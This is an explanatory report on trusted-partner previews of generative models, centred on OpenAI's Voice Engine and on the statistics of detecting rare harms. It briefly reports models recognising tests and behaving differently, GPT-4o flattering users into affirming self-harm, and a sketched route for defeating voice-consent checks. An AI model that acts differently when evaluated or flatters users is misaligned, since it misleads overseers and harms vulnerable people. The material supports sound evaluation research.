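# Can a trusted-partner preview assess a generative model's societal risks before public release?

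## What is a trusted-partner preview, and what would it have to find out?

A trusted-partner preview is a period, before a decision on wider release, in which only selected organisations or people can use a new AI model. The developer, or sometimes a government, chooses these trusted partners, who use the model under agreed terms. Companies hold such previews for generative models, which produce new text, images, sound or video. A preview is often the first step of a staged release, in which the developer gradually makes the model available to more people or with more capability. The last step, if it comes, is general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model.

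The practice of trusted-partner previews predates the term. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Speakers at an expert meeting of the OECD (2023), a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries, later called for "preview use", in which regulators and other chosen parties would get some access to a model and flag its shortcomings before deployment. *Model Deployment Guidance* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, recommended restricting access to the most capable models until developers could demonstrate adequate safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use, such as a refusal, a filter, a watermark, an identity check or an account ban.

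A trusted-partner preview can be a trial that might end in no release, or a short delay before release. OpenAI wrote of "a small group of trusted partners" in 2024, when it previewed its voice-cloning model Voice Engine and had not decided whether to release it. It used the same words in June 2026 for GPT-5.6, but this time the White House had asked for the preview and the company expected a broader release within weeks, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. On the same day, Anthropic got permission to give its model Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. A related legal term, "covered frontier model", refers under US Executive Order 14409 to a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, as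 McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains.

### How a preview differs from other early access

Four other arrangements also put a model in front of outsiders early, and people often run them together with previews.

| | Who uses the model | What they have to do | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-partner preview | A few organisations that the developer or a government picked | Put the model to their own normal use, within the terms | The developer, and the public as far as the developer publishes |
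| Red teaming | Staff, hired experts, volunteers or attack programs | Attack the model on purpose to find its failures | Whoever commissioned the attack, usually the developer |
| Open beta test | Anyone who signs up | Use an unfinished product and report faults | The developer, and anybody a user cares to tell |
| Academic research access | Researchers with a project | Answer a question that they chose themselves | Readers of the published work |
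| Formal outside evaluation | A testing body, public or private | Measure particular abilities or risks by a set method | The evaluator and the developer, sometimes a government |

A preview differs from red teaming most clearly in what the testers are told to do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) ran a pilot that tested chatbots in three ways. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. Red teamers were told to "break" the guardrails, for instance by getting a meal planner to put an allergen into a recipe. Field testers were told to use the same sort of chatbot to plan a meal that suited their diet, and to keep talking until they had what they needed. A partner in a preview is also a field tester, but one who uses the model for business.

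In NIST's example scores, red teaming, field testing and fixed prompts each gave the worst result for one of three applications. The scores don't support the assumption that attackers find everything ordinary users would, and more. On a scale where 10 is the worst, a travel planner scored 2.88 under red teaming and 2.36 under field testing with ordinary users. A television guide scored 3.55 under red teaming and 4.29 under field testing. The meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts, at 6.30. This was a small pilot, and the scores mix trained annotators' labels with testers' own impressions, so the size of the gaps means little.

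An open beta differs from a preview mainly in admitting people whom nobody has vetted, some of them with bad intentions. It can therefore reveal misuse that a preview would not, but only by letting that misuse happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, groups beta tests with "bug bounties", which give users a reason to find and report vulnerabilities. With academic access, a researcher picks the question and can publish an unwelcome answer, whereas a preview partner has often built a product on the model and wants it released.

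Formal evaluators can get models with reduced safeguards, which partners usually don't. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that developers supply such versions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, which had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A hospital trying out a new product normally gets it with the safeguards on. If the product never does anything dangerous there, the hospital cannot tell whether the underlying model is incapable of it or the safeguards prevented it. The developer can also watch what partners do in a preview. Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal of double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot know exactly which tests the evaluator runs and the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters.

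### The questions inside "societal risk"

Discussions of risk before a release tend to mix misuse potential with societal risk. Misuse potential is how much harm malicious users could do with the model. Societal risk is harm to groups or institutions, and it depends on how many people use the model and how others respond, as well as on what the model can do. It can arise even when no user means harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's tests in April 2025 reportedly missed that its GPT-4o model had become so flattering that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

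A preview that set out to assess all this would have to answer five questions:

- What can the model do?
- Who would misuse it, and how?
- Do the safeguards hold?
- How do people react to its output?
- What changes when millions use it?

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, divides evaluation into three layers according to what the evaluator looks at. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts in isolation. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or encounter its output. The systemic impact layer covers the system's surroundings, such as an institution, an economy or the natural environment. The paper's reasoning comes from safety engineering, where checking each component and adding up the results worked for constrained industrial processes but stopped working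 once people and software could interact freely. Evaluators can work on the layers in any order or all at once.

The questions about abilities and safeguards belong mostly to the capability layer, those about people's reactions to the human interaction layer, and those about mass use to the systemic impact layer. Misuse doesn't have its own layer. The scheme assigns the difficulty a malicious person has in getting what they want from a model to human interaction, but what they then do with it can fall under any layer.

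Suppose a company has built a tool that clones a voice from a short recording.

The tool's capabilities are the easiest thing to find out. These include how many seconds of speech it needs, whether a crackling voicemail is enough, whether it works as well in Swahili as in English, and whether it can keep up with a live phone call. The developer can test most of this alone, though standard tests were scarce when Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2023 and found only four publicly documented safety evaluations for audio. They also warn against the shortcut of transcribing the audio and checking the text. A transcript of "Call me back on this number" looks harmless because it doesn't show whose voice is speaking, and the harm depends on that.

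The likely misusers include a fraudster who phones a grandmother as her grandson, a campaign worker who fakes a candidate, a former husband, and a bored fifteen-year-old. Some of them could already hire a mimic or use a rival product, so a preview would have to find out how much the new tool adds to what each could do without it. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not, on a task related to harm. AI companies have run such trials on the planning of biological attacks. For the voice tool, volunteers could try to impersonate, over the phone, a stranger who has consented, with half using the new tool and half using whatever is already on the market.

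The preview would also have to test the safeguards. The company might require a recorded statement of consent from the speaker, block the voices of prominent people and put an inaudible watermark in every clip. Testers will look for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, which here could be a doctored consent recording. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists, and they cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems already on the market. Weidinger and colleagues add that red teaming is limited by the testers' imagination, skill and knowledge of the context, and that new kinds of failure typically appear once the public has the system.

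Experiments on listeners can test how people react to a cloned voice, such as whether a clerk transfers money because the voice sounds like the manager's, and whether a spoken notice that the voice is artificial makes any difference. Small experiments can miss small effects, and their participants are often educated people from rich countries. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024) concentrates on harms that build up over repeated use and that no single output reveals, such as overreliance or a one-sided attachment. A widow who hears her husband's cloned voice once may be comforted, but a preview of a few months would end before anyone knew how a year of nightly conversations with it affected her.

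The effects of mass use are the hardest to assess. If anybody can clone a voice, banks that recognise customers by voice have to find another method, families may agree on passwords, and a politician caught on tape can say that the tape is fake. The outcome depends on both the tool and how banks, families and newspapers respond to it, and they have little reason to respond while only a dozen firms have access.

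Weidinger and colleagues list staged release and pilot studies as methods for the systemic layer because their "systems" can be small. A pilot in one hospital can show how a tool changes care there, which is a systemic effect, but it will show nothing about banking. To assess effects on a whole society before release, they suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies. Observing those effects directly requires post-release monitoring, which means watching how people use a model, and what harm follows, after it is generally available.

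### Whether the three layers still stand

Nobody seems to have overturned the scheme. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) restates it unchanged. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to misinformation: model outputs show whether statements are accurate, studies of people show whether anyone believes them, and only the wider system shows how they spread.

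*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject differently, separating a model's immediate outputs from their secondary effects on daily life and work, and from tertiary effects that accumulate over longer periods. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) classifies the evidence rather than the effects. Abstract knowledge concerns what a model can do in principle, contextual knowledge concerns what happens in one deployment, and systematic knowledge comes from long studies across many sites. By this classification, a preview with a handful of partners yields contextual knowledge, and would need many more sites and much more time to yield systematic knowledge.

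In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) separate properties of the model from effects on people and society. They chose this two-level split over the DeepMind work, which they considered too narrowly about model behaviour. That objection seems odd, since the DeepMind paper's main aim is to look beyond the model, but they may have meant its list of harms. They studied only the model level, reasoning that the rest depends on how people deploy the model. Even at that level, they found that coverage of social impact was sparse and often superficial across 186 reports that developers issued at release. Evaluations that looked beyond the model were also scarce. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of human interaction and fewer than 10% took account of the broader context.

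### The case for previews and the case against

That shortage is a reason to hold previews. Partners are mostly organisations that build services on a model, and Weidinger and colleagues judge such organisations best placed to study human interaction because they see what users do, which often differs from what the designers intended. A company that makes school software will find out that children shout at the voice tool, or that parents want to use their own voices, even if nobody planned to test for either.

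The other main argument is timing. Safety engineers hold that the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise exponentially over a system's life. Before launch, a developer can add a consent check to the voice tool in a few weeks, but after launch it cannot recall cloned recordings already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues compare field tests to drug trials, which start small and controlled and then widen to uncover new side effects. A more recent reason to favour real use over formal tests is that some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research concluded for this reason that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its makers intended. A partner's everyday work probably looks less like a test.

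But the make-up of the group limits what a preview can find. The group is small, so it may never meet a rare harm. It is friendly, because the developer or a government picked it. Its terms also forbid the conduct that the developer most needs to know about. Unlike a drug trial, which enrols people who have the disease, a preview of a voice tool does not enrol fraudsters. Even drug trials miss a good deal. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues call unexpected side effects and off-label use (taking a drug for an unapproved purpose) nearly impossible to anticipate before release, and give the example of a heart inflammation linked to COVID-19 vaccines. An incident database helped reveal it after the rollout, and health authorities then changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

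*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on ten years of community-led audits, distinguishes a model from the system built around it and from that system's impact, and argues that evaluators should focus on outcomes among the people affected. A preview gets closer to those people than a benchmark does, but only to the ones its partners serve. It can miss people who are affected without being any partner's customer, such as the grandmother who picks up the phone.

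Small trials can also give wrong answers, not just incomplete ones. Weidinger and colleagues note that an effect seen in a pilot may vanish once everybody adopts the technology and the rest of the economy adjusts. A dubbing studio with early access to the voice tool might win work and hire more staff. If every studio had the tool, that advantage would disappear, and voice actors might lose their jobs.

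## What did the Voice Engine preview show?

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. The model reads a text aloud in a close copy of a person's voice, given 15 seconds of that person speaking. OpenAI trained it on recordings paired with transcripts, according to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). It generates speech by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step until the result sounds like the sampled person saying the words. OpenAI doesn't have to retrain the model for each speaker, so anyone with access could copy a new person's voice as soon as they found a recording, and a great many people have 15 seconds of speech online.

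### From prototype to product

ChatGPT users had been listening to Voice Engine for six months before OpenAI announced it. The company first tested the model internally on public and private voice samples, and from the summer of 2023 it showed the technology to senior policymakers in several countries. In September 2023 it began using Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken replies. In November it gave developers a text-to-speech service with six preset voices, each of which the model had copied from a 15-second sample of a professional actor. OpenAI held back only the ability to add new voices, which it let a few partners try in late 2023.

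OpenAI had planned to expand access. It told reporters in early March 2024 that up to 100 developers would get the tool through an application process, according to The Japan Times (2024). BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn't be allowed to use anyway* (2025), citing a TechCrunch report, says the tool was due to launch on 7 March as Custom Voices. OpenAI had set prices and wanted developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways. On 19 March it applied for a trademark on the name Voice Engine. Ten days later it announced the model but opened no applications, and about 10 developers had access.

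The Japan Times reported that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI had scaled back its plans after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. OpenAI therefore credited its one known change of plan to people it had consulted, and didn't mention anything that happened during the partners' tests. It didn't publish what those people had told it. They may have pointed out a risk that OpenAI had overlooked, or they may have just disliked launching a voice cloner eight months before a presidential election.

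In March 2025, OpenAI restricted its new speech models to preset voices and wrote in *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) that it was still exploring ways for developers to use their own voices. BGR reported that in May 2025, about a year and a half after the first partner tests, Voice Engine was still available only to a short list of partners.

Three years after the first partner tests, OpenAI has still not made voice cloning from a recording generally available. It released Custom Voices to "eligible customers" on 15 December 2025, according to its *Changelog*. A week later, OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) described this as "broader access", which suggests that some customers already had it. To clone a voice, a customer uploads a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent in one of 16 languages, and a sample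 of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate. The voices in the two recordings must match. OpenAI allows each organisation 20 such voices, gives no criteria for eligibility in its guide, and refers applicants to its sales team. It kept that arrangement for its newest voice model, according to *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026).

### Is Custom Voices the same thing as Voice Engine?

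The product probably grew out of the 2024 plan, though its underlying model probably didn't. If BGR's account is right, OpenAI intended to sell Voice Engine's cloning under the same name it used 21 months later. The product's rules also closely resemble what the company proposed in 2024. OpenAI argued in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), its announcement of the preview, that any broad release of such technology should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice. The consent recording is such a check.

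The technical evidence suggests otherwise. By June 2024, OpenAI was calling Voice Engine one of its "previous models", in contrast to GPT-4o, which handles text and sound together. In March 2025, The Decoder concluded that GPT-4o's abilities appeared to have replaced Voice Engine. The examples in OpenAI's developer guide *Text to speech* run custom voices on newer models, including gpt-4o-mini-tts, which OpenAI built on a version of GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't mention Voice Engine in its guide to Custom Voices and has not publicly connected the two.

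The distinction affects how useful the preview was. Lessons about obtaining a speaker's consent would apply fairly well to a new model, but lessons about how Voice Engine behaves, such as which accents it gets wrong or how often its watermark survives editing, might not. If a preview runs long, the developer may learn a good deal about a model it no longer intends to sell.

### What the partners did

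OpenAI named five of its partners and described what each had done.

| Partner | Use of Voice Engine | Did it need one particular person's voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Learning, an education company | Scripted voice-overs and, with GPT-4, spoken replies to individual pupils | No, it wanted a wider range of voices |
| HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses | Translating videos into other languages in the speaker's own voice | Yes |
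| Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers | Spoken feedback for workers in languages such as Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya | No |
| Livox, a communication app for people with disabilities | Voices for people who cannot speak, consistent from one language to the next | Usually no, users choose a voice that suits them |
| Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of a non-profit health system | Giving patients with speech impairments their own voices back | Yes |

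These are good uses. In the last, three doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project.

These examples are weak evidence, though. OpenAI reported that Age of Learning had made more content for a wider audience, and that a French speaker's cloned voice keeps its French accent in English. It didn't say how many listeners there were, compare the cloned voices with the preset ones, or describe a use that failed. OpenAI chose the examples to illustrate an announcement, so they are a poor guide to how the tests went overall.

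The school video was also evidence of potential misuse, though OpenAI presented it only as a medical success. It showed that Voice Engine didn't need a studio recording, or one made for voice cloning. This let the doctors help a patient who could no longer record a fresh sample, but it would also let a fraudster clone a stranger's voice from a holiday video. But OpenAI could have learned the same thing in an afternoon by trying a few old videos itself.

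The last column of the table shows that three of the five partners could have managed without copying a particular person's voice, since they mainly needed more voices or voices in more languages. OpenAI eventually split the product along similar lines. Since 16 October 2026, all of its developer customers have been able to create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", without a recording. Copying a real person's voice from a recording still requires passing the eligibility check. OpenAI hasn't attributed this division to the preview, but a preview can support the conclusion that much of the benefit didn't depend on the dangerous ability to copy real people's voices.

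Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, customers using the open version still may not use a description to reproduce a person's voice without consent. OpenAI also excludes the open version's voices from its usual promise to cover customers' legal costs if someone sues over the output.

### Which risks could the partners have revealed?

The partners agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right, to get explicit and informed consent from the original speaker, and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They also agreed not to build any feature that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio so that it could trace a clip to its origin, and it monitored how the partners used the model.

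In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was worried about deception in an election year, the security of banks that recognise customers by voice, the unauthorised use of people's voices, and the public not realising how good the fakes had become. Hardly any of these problems could have appeared in the partners' work.

No partner worked in politics, so none was going to imitate a candidate, and a children's education company had no reason to call banks in other people's voices. OpenAI could have tested the banking risk directly by cloning the voices of consenting volunteers and having them try the clones on their own accounts with the banks' permission, but that would have been an experiment rather than a preview. OpenAI also barred partners from letting users create voices. This removed the most informative source of evidence, because the people most likely to misuse a cloning feature are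 strangers who sign up for another company's app.

HeyGen was a possible exception because its videos come from business customers OpenAI had not chosen. A customer might have uploaded a video of someone who never agreed to be cloned, or been careless about what a person had consented to. For example, an employee who agreed to appear in an English training film may not have agreed to appear in a Portuguese sales video. A few months of HeyGen's ordinary business could have shown how often such problems arise and whether anyone catches them.

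The partners could also have learned whether listeners understood the disclosure and how they reacted to the voices, which field use is supposed to be good at revealing. Age of Learning's voices spoke to children, and a young child may hear the notice that a voice is artificial without understanding it. Dimagi's health workers might have trusted advice more, or less, because it came in a familiar language and a human-sounding voice. In a hospital, a patient's family might react in unexpected ways when she gets her old voice back.

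OpenAI has published no misuse results from the preview. Its accounts from March and June 2024 describe no incidents and don't say how many attempts the monitoring caught or how often the watermark survived. Nor do they say that the company looked for misuse and found none. Its comment to the press a year later was similar. BGR reported that OpenAI said it was learning from the partners to improve the model's "usefulness and safety", and that it listed speech therapy, language learning, customer support, video game characters and AI avatars as uses. The company may know much more than it has released, and it did say that the small deployments were informing its safeguards. But OpenAI had already endorsed checking the speaker's consent, the safeguard that most resembles a product of the preview, in its March 2024 announcement, so the check's later appearance can't be credited to what the partners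 found afterwards.

The same announcement proposed a "no-go voice list" to block clones that sound too much like prominent people. OpenAI's current guide to Custom Voices does not mention such a list for recordings. The company may use one without saying so, or it may have decided that the consent recording makes it unnecessary.

### What happened where anyone could clone a voice

Several start-ups were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI announced the Voice Engine preview, some of them to the general public, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024).

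ElevenLabs, one of these start-ups, opened a beta version of its cloning tool to the public in January 2023. Within days, users of the message board 4chan were sharing clips in which the cloned voices of celebrities said hateful things. In one, a clone of the actress Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse that month and asked the public to suggest further safeguards. It said that it could trace any clip to the user who had made it, but this had evidently not deterred these users. The company then restricted cloning to paid accounts, so that users would at least have to give payment details.

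OpenAI's preview could hardly have produced that discovery, because it had no anonymous users. The open beta showed that some people would abuse the tool almost immediately, and roughly how, but it didn't show what share of users abused it or whether fraudsters would find it as convenient as pranksters did.

In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, checked the safeguards on six companies' voice-cloning products by trying to clone a voice from publicly available audio. Four of the six, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of making sure that the speaker had agreed. Typically the user just had to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. The other two companies made unauthorised cloning harder. The test was small, but it produced publishable findings on whether the safeguards worked, without a preview, a partnership or the developers' permission.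 OpenAI could have commissioned the same kind of test on Voice Engine at any time and published the result.

One commentator at GZERO Media argued that OpenAI didn't need limited testing to understand the risks, because so much evidence was already public. Criminals were phoning parents in imitations of their children's voices, and robocalls in a fake version of President Biden's voice had reached thousands of New Hampshire voters just before the state's presidential primary. The commentator was right that the risks existed, but the argument is less convincing about their size or about which safeguards work. A preview that included some hostile testing could have helped identify effective safeguards. OpenAI did plan hostile testing of GPT-4o's voice, which a later section discusses.

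### What does withholding one model achieve?

The rivals have since come closer to OpenAI's level of caution in checking speakers' consent, but they have made voice cloning much more widely available. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched voice cloning for developers on 1 May 2026, according to LatestLY's *xAI Voice Cloning API Launched, Allows Developers To Create Custom AI Voices* (2026). A user records about a minute of speech and has a working clone in under two minutes. Users can make up to 30 voices free on xAI's website, but only Enterprise customers can automate the process. Before cloning, the user has to read out a passphrase, which the system checks as they speak, and the system then compares their voice with the one in the sample. xAI says this makes it impossible to clone somebody else's voice or an existing recording, according to The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature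 turns a minute of speech*.

A consent check may not make unauthorized cloning impossible. Suppose a fraudster has a recording of a grandmother and wants to clone her voice with a company that requires her spoken consent. He could first clone it with a less strict rival's tool, have that clone read the consent sentence, and submit the result. OpenAI publishes its consent sentences in its public guide, so he would know what the clone had to say. xAI's live passphrase makes this harder because he would have to produce the fake on the spot, but fast cloning tools might manage it. Either company may have ways of detecting synthetic speech that would stop him. Still, each company's consent check depends partly on the checks at every other company, and friendly partners with genuine consent would never test that weakness.

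Competing tools also reduce the harm that withholding Voice Engine can prevent. For example, 1,000 people might commit fraud with Voice Engine if OpenAI sold it openly, but 900 of them might use another company's tool if it didn't. If that tool works equally well, withholding Voice Engine stops only the other 100. If it is slower, more expensive or less convincing, withholding Voice Engine also spares some of the 900's victims. These figures are invented, and any estimate of the benefit needs real ones, which the partners could not supply. An uplift trial could provide part of the answer.

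There is reason to think that withholding Voice Engine stopped some fraudsters. OpenAI had an enormous audience, and many people who would never look for a specialist cloning site would have tried a button in ChatGPT. BGR made roughly this argument in 2025, adding that the planned prices were low enough to attract scammers. But Axios' *OpenAI reveals artificial intelligence tool to re-create human voices* (2024) predicted on the day of the announcement that similar tools with fewer safeguards would appear whatever OpenAI did. Withholding the tool probably did more to keep out casual misusers than determined ones, and it did less each year as the alternatives improved.

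Every company can use the rivals argument, and if each developer releases its model because the others have, no preview can lead to a decision not to release. A common minimum standard would avoid this problem, and one may be forming around consent. Microsoft also requires a recorded statement in which the speaker names themselves and the company that will use the voice. A fraudster who faces the same check at every company is worse off than one who is blocked by OpenAI but can use a competitor's model. However, four of the six companies in the Consumer Reports test had no such check, so the standard was far from universal in 2025.

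Early in 2026 OpenAI quietly acquired Weights.gg, a start-up with about six employees, where users shared tools for cloning the voices of Taylor Swift, Samuel L. Jackson and Donald Trump, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bought a voice cloning startup famous for celebrity imitations* (2026). Weights.gg said goodbye to its users on 1 April, and OpenAI is not planning a similar product. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Adds Voice AI Startup Weights.gg to Its Stable*, citing The New York Times, reported that OpenAI's position on releasing its cloning technology had not changed in two years. That seems slightly inconsistent with the sale of Custom Voices since the previous December, unless "release" means making the technology available to everyone.

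OpenAI responded to the problem of rivals by saying that the preview had a second purpose. It wanted people to understand where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not", and it urged four changes. Banks should stop relying on voices to identify customers, governments should explore policies to protect people's voices, the public should learn what AI can fake, and the industry should get better at tracing where a recording came from. In March 2024 OpenAI presented these changes as recommendations and promised that the tests would help it decide whether and how to release the model. By June it was presenting them as goals that the preview supported, and the preview could succeed at those without uncovering any misuse.

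This defence has some merit. A warning is still useful when rivals sell the same thing, and may even be more useful, since people will encounter the rivals' tools first. A warning also has some credibility when it comes from a company that is holding back its own product. The timing was at least helpful for banks, which need years to replace a security system.

But OpenAI did not need the partners to give this warning. It could have done so through a public demonstration with a few consenting volunteers, and it had been giving policymakers private demonstrations since the previous summer. The company has also published no evidence that the announcement changed what banks or governments did. The clearest official response to voice cloning in those months came before OpenAI announced Voice Engine. After the fake Biden calls, the US Federal Communications Commission declared AI-generated voices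 in scam robocalls illegal.

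## How likely is a small group to meet a rare harm?

OpenAI has not said whether any of the ten or so developers who first had access to Voice Engine misused it. If none did, that would be good evidence against a kind of misuse that most customers commit, but almost no evidence against a kind that one customer in a thousand commits, because a group that small would probably include no such customer.

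### The chance of seeing anything

Let p be the probability that a single use of a model causes a particular harm. If uses are independent, the probability that none of n uses causes the harm is (1 − p)^n. The chance that a preview of n uses shows the harm at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a harm happens once in 100,000 uses, a preview of 10,000 uses has about a 9.5% chance of showing it. The chance of seeing no cases is 0.99999^10,000, or 90.5%, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for a safety test of that size. If the public then uses the model 100 million times, the harm will happen about 1,000 times.

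| The harm happens once in | Chance that 10,000 uses show it | Uses needed for a 95% chance | Expected harms in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 uses | Almost 100% | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 uses | Almost 100% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 uses | 63% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 uses | 9.5% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 uses | 1% | 3,000,000 | 100 |

These figures hold only if the developer learns of every harm. If the developer hears about only one case in ten, the 9.5% chance falls to about 1%. This is a concern for a voice cloner because the victim of a convincing fake may never learn that the voice was cloned.

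The same formula also shows which harm rates a preview can rule out if no harm occurs. The highest rate that would still produce no harm in n uses 5% of the time is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety staff use it routinely, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

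By this rule, a developer with 10,000 clean preview uses can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3 in 10,000. A rate below that limit could still mean anything from no harms to almost 30,000 across the public's 100 million uses.

Clean results have some value, and Kaur argues against critics of safety testing who come close to calling them worthless. If a harm occurs once in 100 uses, a tester is unlikely to see 299 clean uses in a row. Clean results are weaker evidence about rarer harms. Suppose a developer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or half that. After 10,000 clean uses, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to only about 51%. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds a hundredfold toward the lower rate would take 921,028 clean uses.

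The developer would learn more from observing one harm, which would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 66%. So when a harm is rare, seeing it in a small preview is stronger evidence for the higher rate than not seeing it is for the lower rate. The reverse can hold for common harms.

### Why ten partners count for so little

Uses by the same partner tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 uses by ten partners provide less information about a rare harm than 10,000 independent uses would. If an education company's first hundred maths lessons are harmless, its next nine hundred probably will be too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is how strongly they resemble one another, from 0 to 1. With ten partners, 1,000 uses each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 100.9. The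 10,000 uses then provide about as much information as 99 independent ones, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.03% to about 3%. The 0.1 is only illustrative, but even a modest resemblance between a partner's uses removes most of the information in the sample. Kaur warns that putting the corrected number of uses into these formulas is a rough approximation.

For deliberate misuse, it is better to count partners than uses, because whether a use is fraudulent depends mostly on which firm is using the model. Ten partners who don't misuse the model therefore count as ten observations. The exact 95% upper bound on the share of misusers, q, solves (1 − q)^10 = 0.05, which gives about 26%. Even if a quarter of all the organisations that might have been picked were misusers, there would be a more than 5% chance that a group of ten contained none of them.

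The rule of three would have given 30%, because it is inaccurate for samples this small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note for medical researchers, recommends a different formula, which also works at other confidence levels. Even at 80% confidence, ten partners who meet no harm leave an upper bound of 15%, which is still too high to rule out a rare harm. Lowering the 95% bound to 1% would take 299 such partners, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000.

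The model's failures cluster too. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each prompt three times on several models. There were no failures in 81.7% of the prompt-model combinations, and a small number of combinations produced most of the failures. A tester who misses those prompts will think the model is safe.

A partner who tries a request once and sees a refusal can also learn rather little about what a persistent user would get. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without a jailbreak. On a single try, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the model least prone to harmful answers,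 the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Hostile testing partly addresses this problem. Kaur counts an expert who tries a hundred attacks, each based on the result of the last, as one trial, but that trial can provide strong evidence. If an attacker would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a failed attack lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the harm occurs once in 1,000 uses of an unsafe model and half as often in an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm to provide the same evidence. However, the developer has to know the attacker's success rate against an unsafe model, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report it.

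### What vetting does to the sample

The developer picks partners to keep bad ones out, so partners are not the random draw from future users that the calculations so far have assumed.

In a hypothetical pool of a million applicants, 1 in 1,000 is malicious. The developer's vetting admits 1% of the malicious applicants and half of the honest ones, or 10 malicious partners and 499,500 honest ones. About 1 partner in 50,000 is therefore malicious. If the public resembles the applicants, and malicious people misuse the model equally often in either setting, the preview's misuse rate is about one-fiftieth of the public's.

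In the earlier example, a form of misuse that occurs once in 100,000 public uses would then occur about once in 5 million preview uses, so a preview of 10,000 uses would have a 0.2% chance of showing it. These admission rates are invented, but the factor of fifty is the ratio between them (50% to 1%), and that ratio grows as the vetting improves. If the developer admitted only 0.1% of malicious applicants, the preview would be safer, but it would understate the public misuse rate by a factor of 500.

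A bigger preview does not help with this. A hundred million uses by vetted partners would give a very precise estimate of how often vetted partners misuse the model. The developer could in principle multiply that estimate by fifty, but only if it knew how many malicious applicants it had turned away and how many malicious people had not applied. Kaur argues more generally that finding no harm on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on harm under another set, unless something links the two.

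Vetting partners distorts estimates of accidental harm less than estimates of deliberate misuse. A model that gives bad medical advice will give it to honest people too, and a partner running a health service may well see it. But that partner's users may differ from the public in age, language or state of mind.

### Forecasting harms that nobody has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, is the best attempt to overcome the limits of small samples. A model may refuse two requests at first but, if asked repeatedly, comply with one of them once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can measure it even when nothing has gone wrong.

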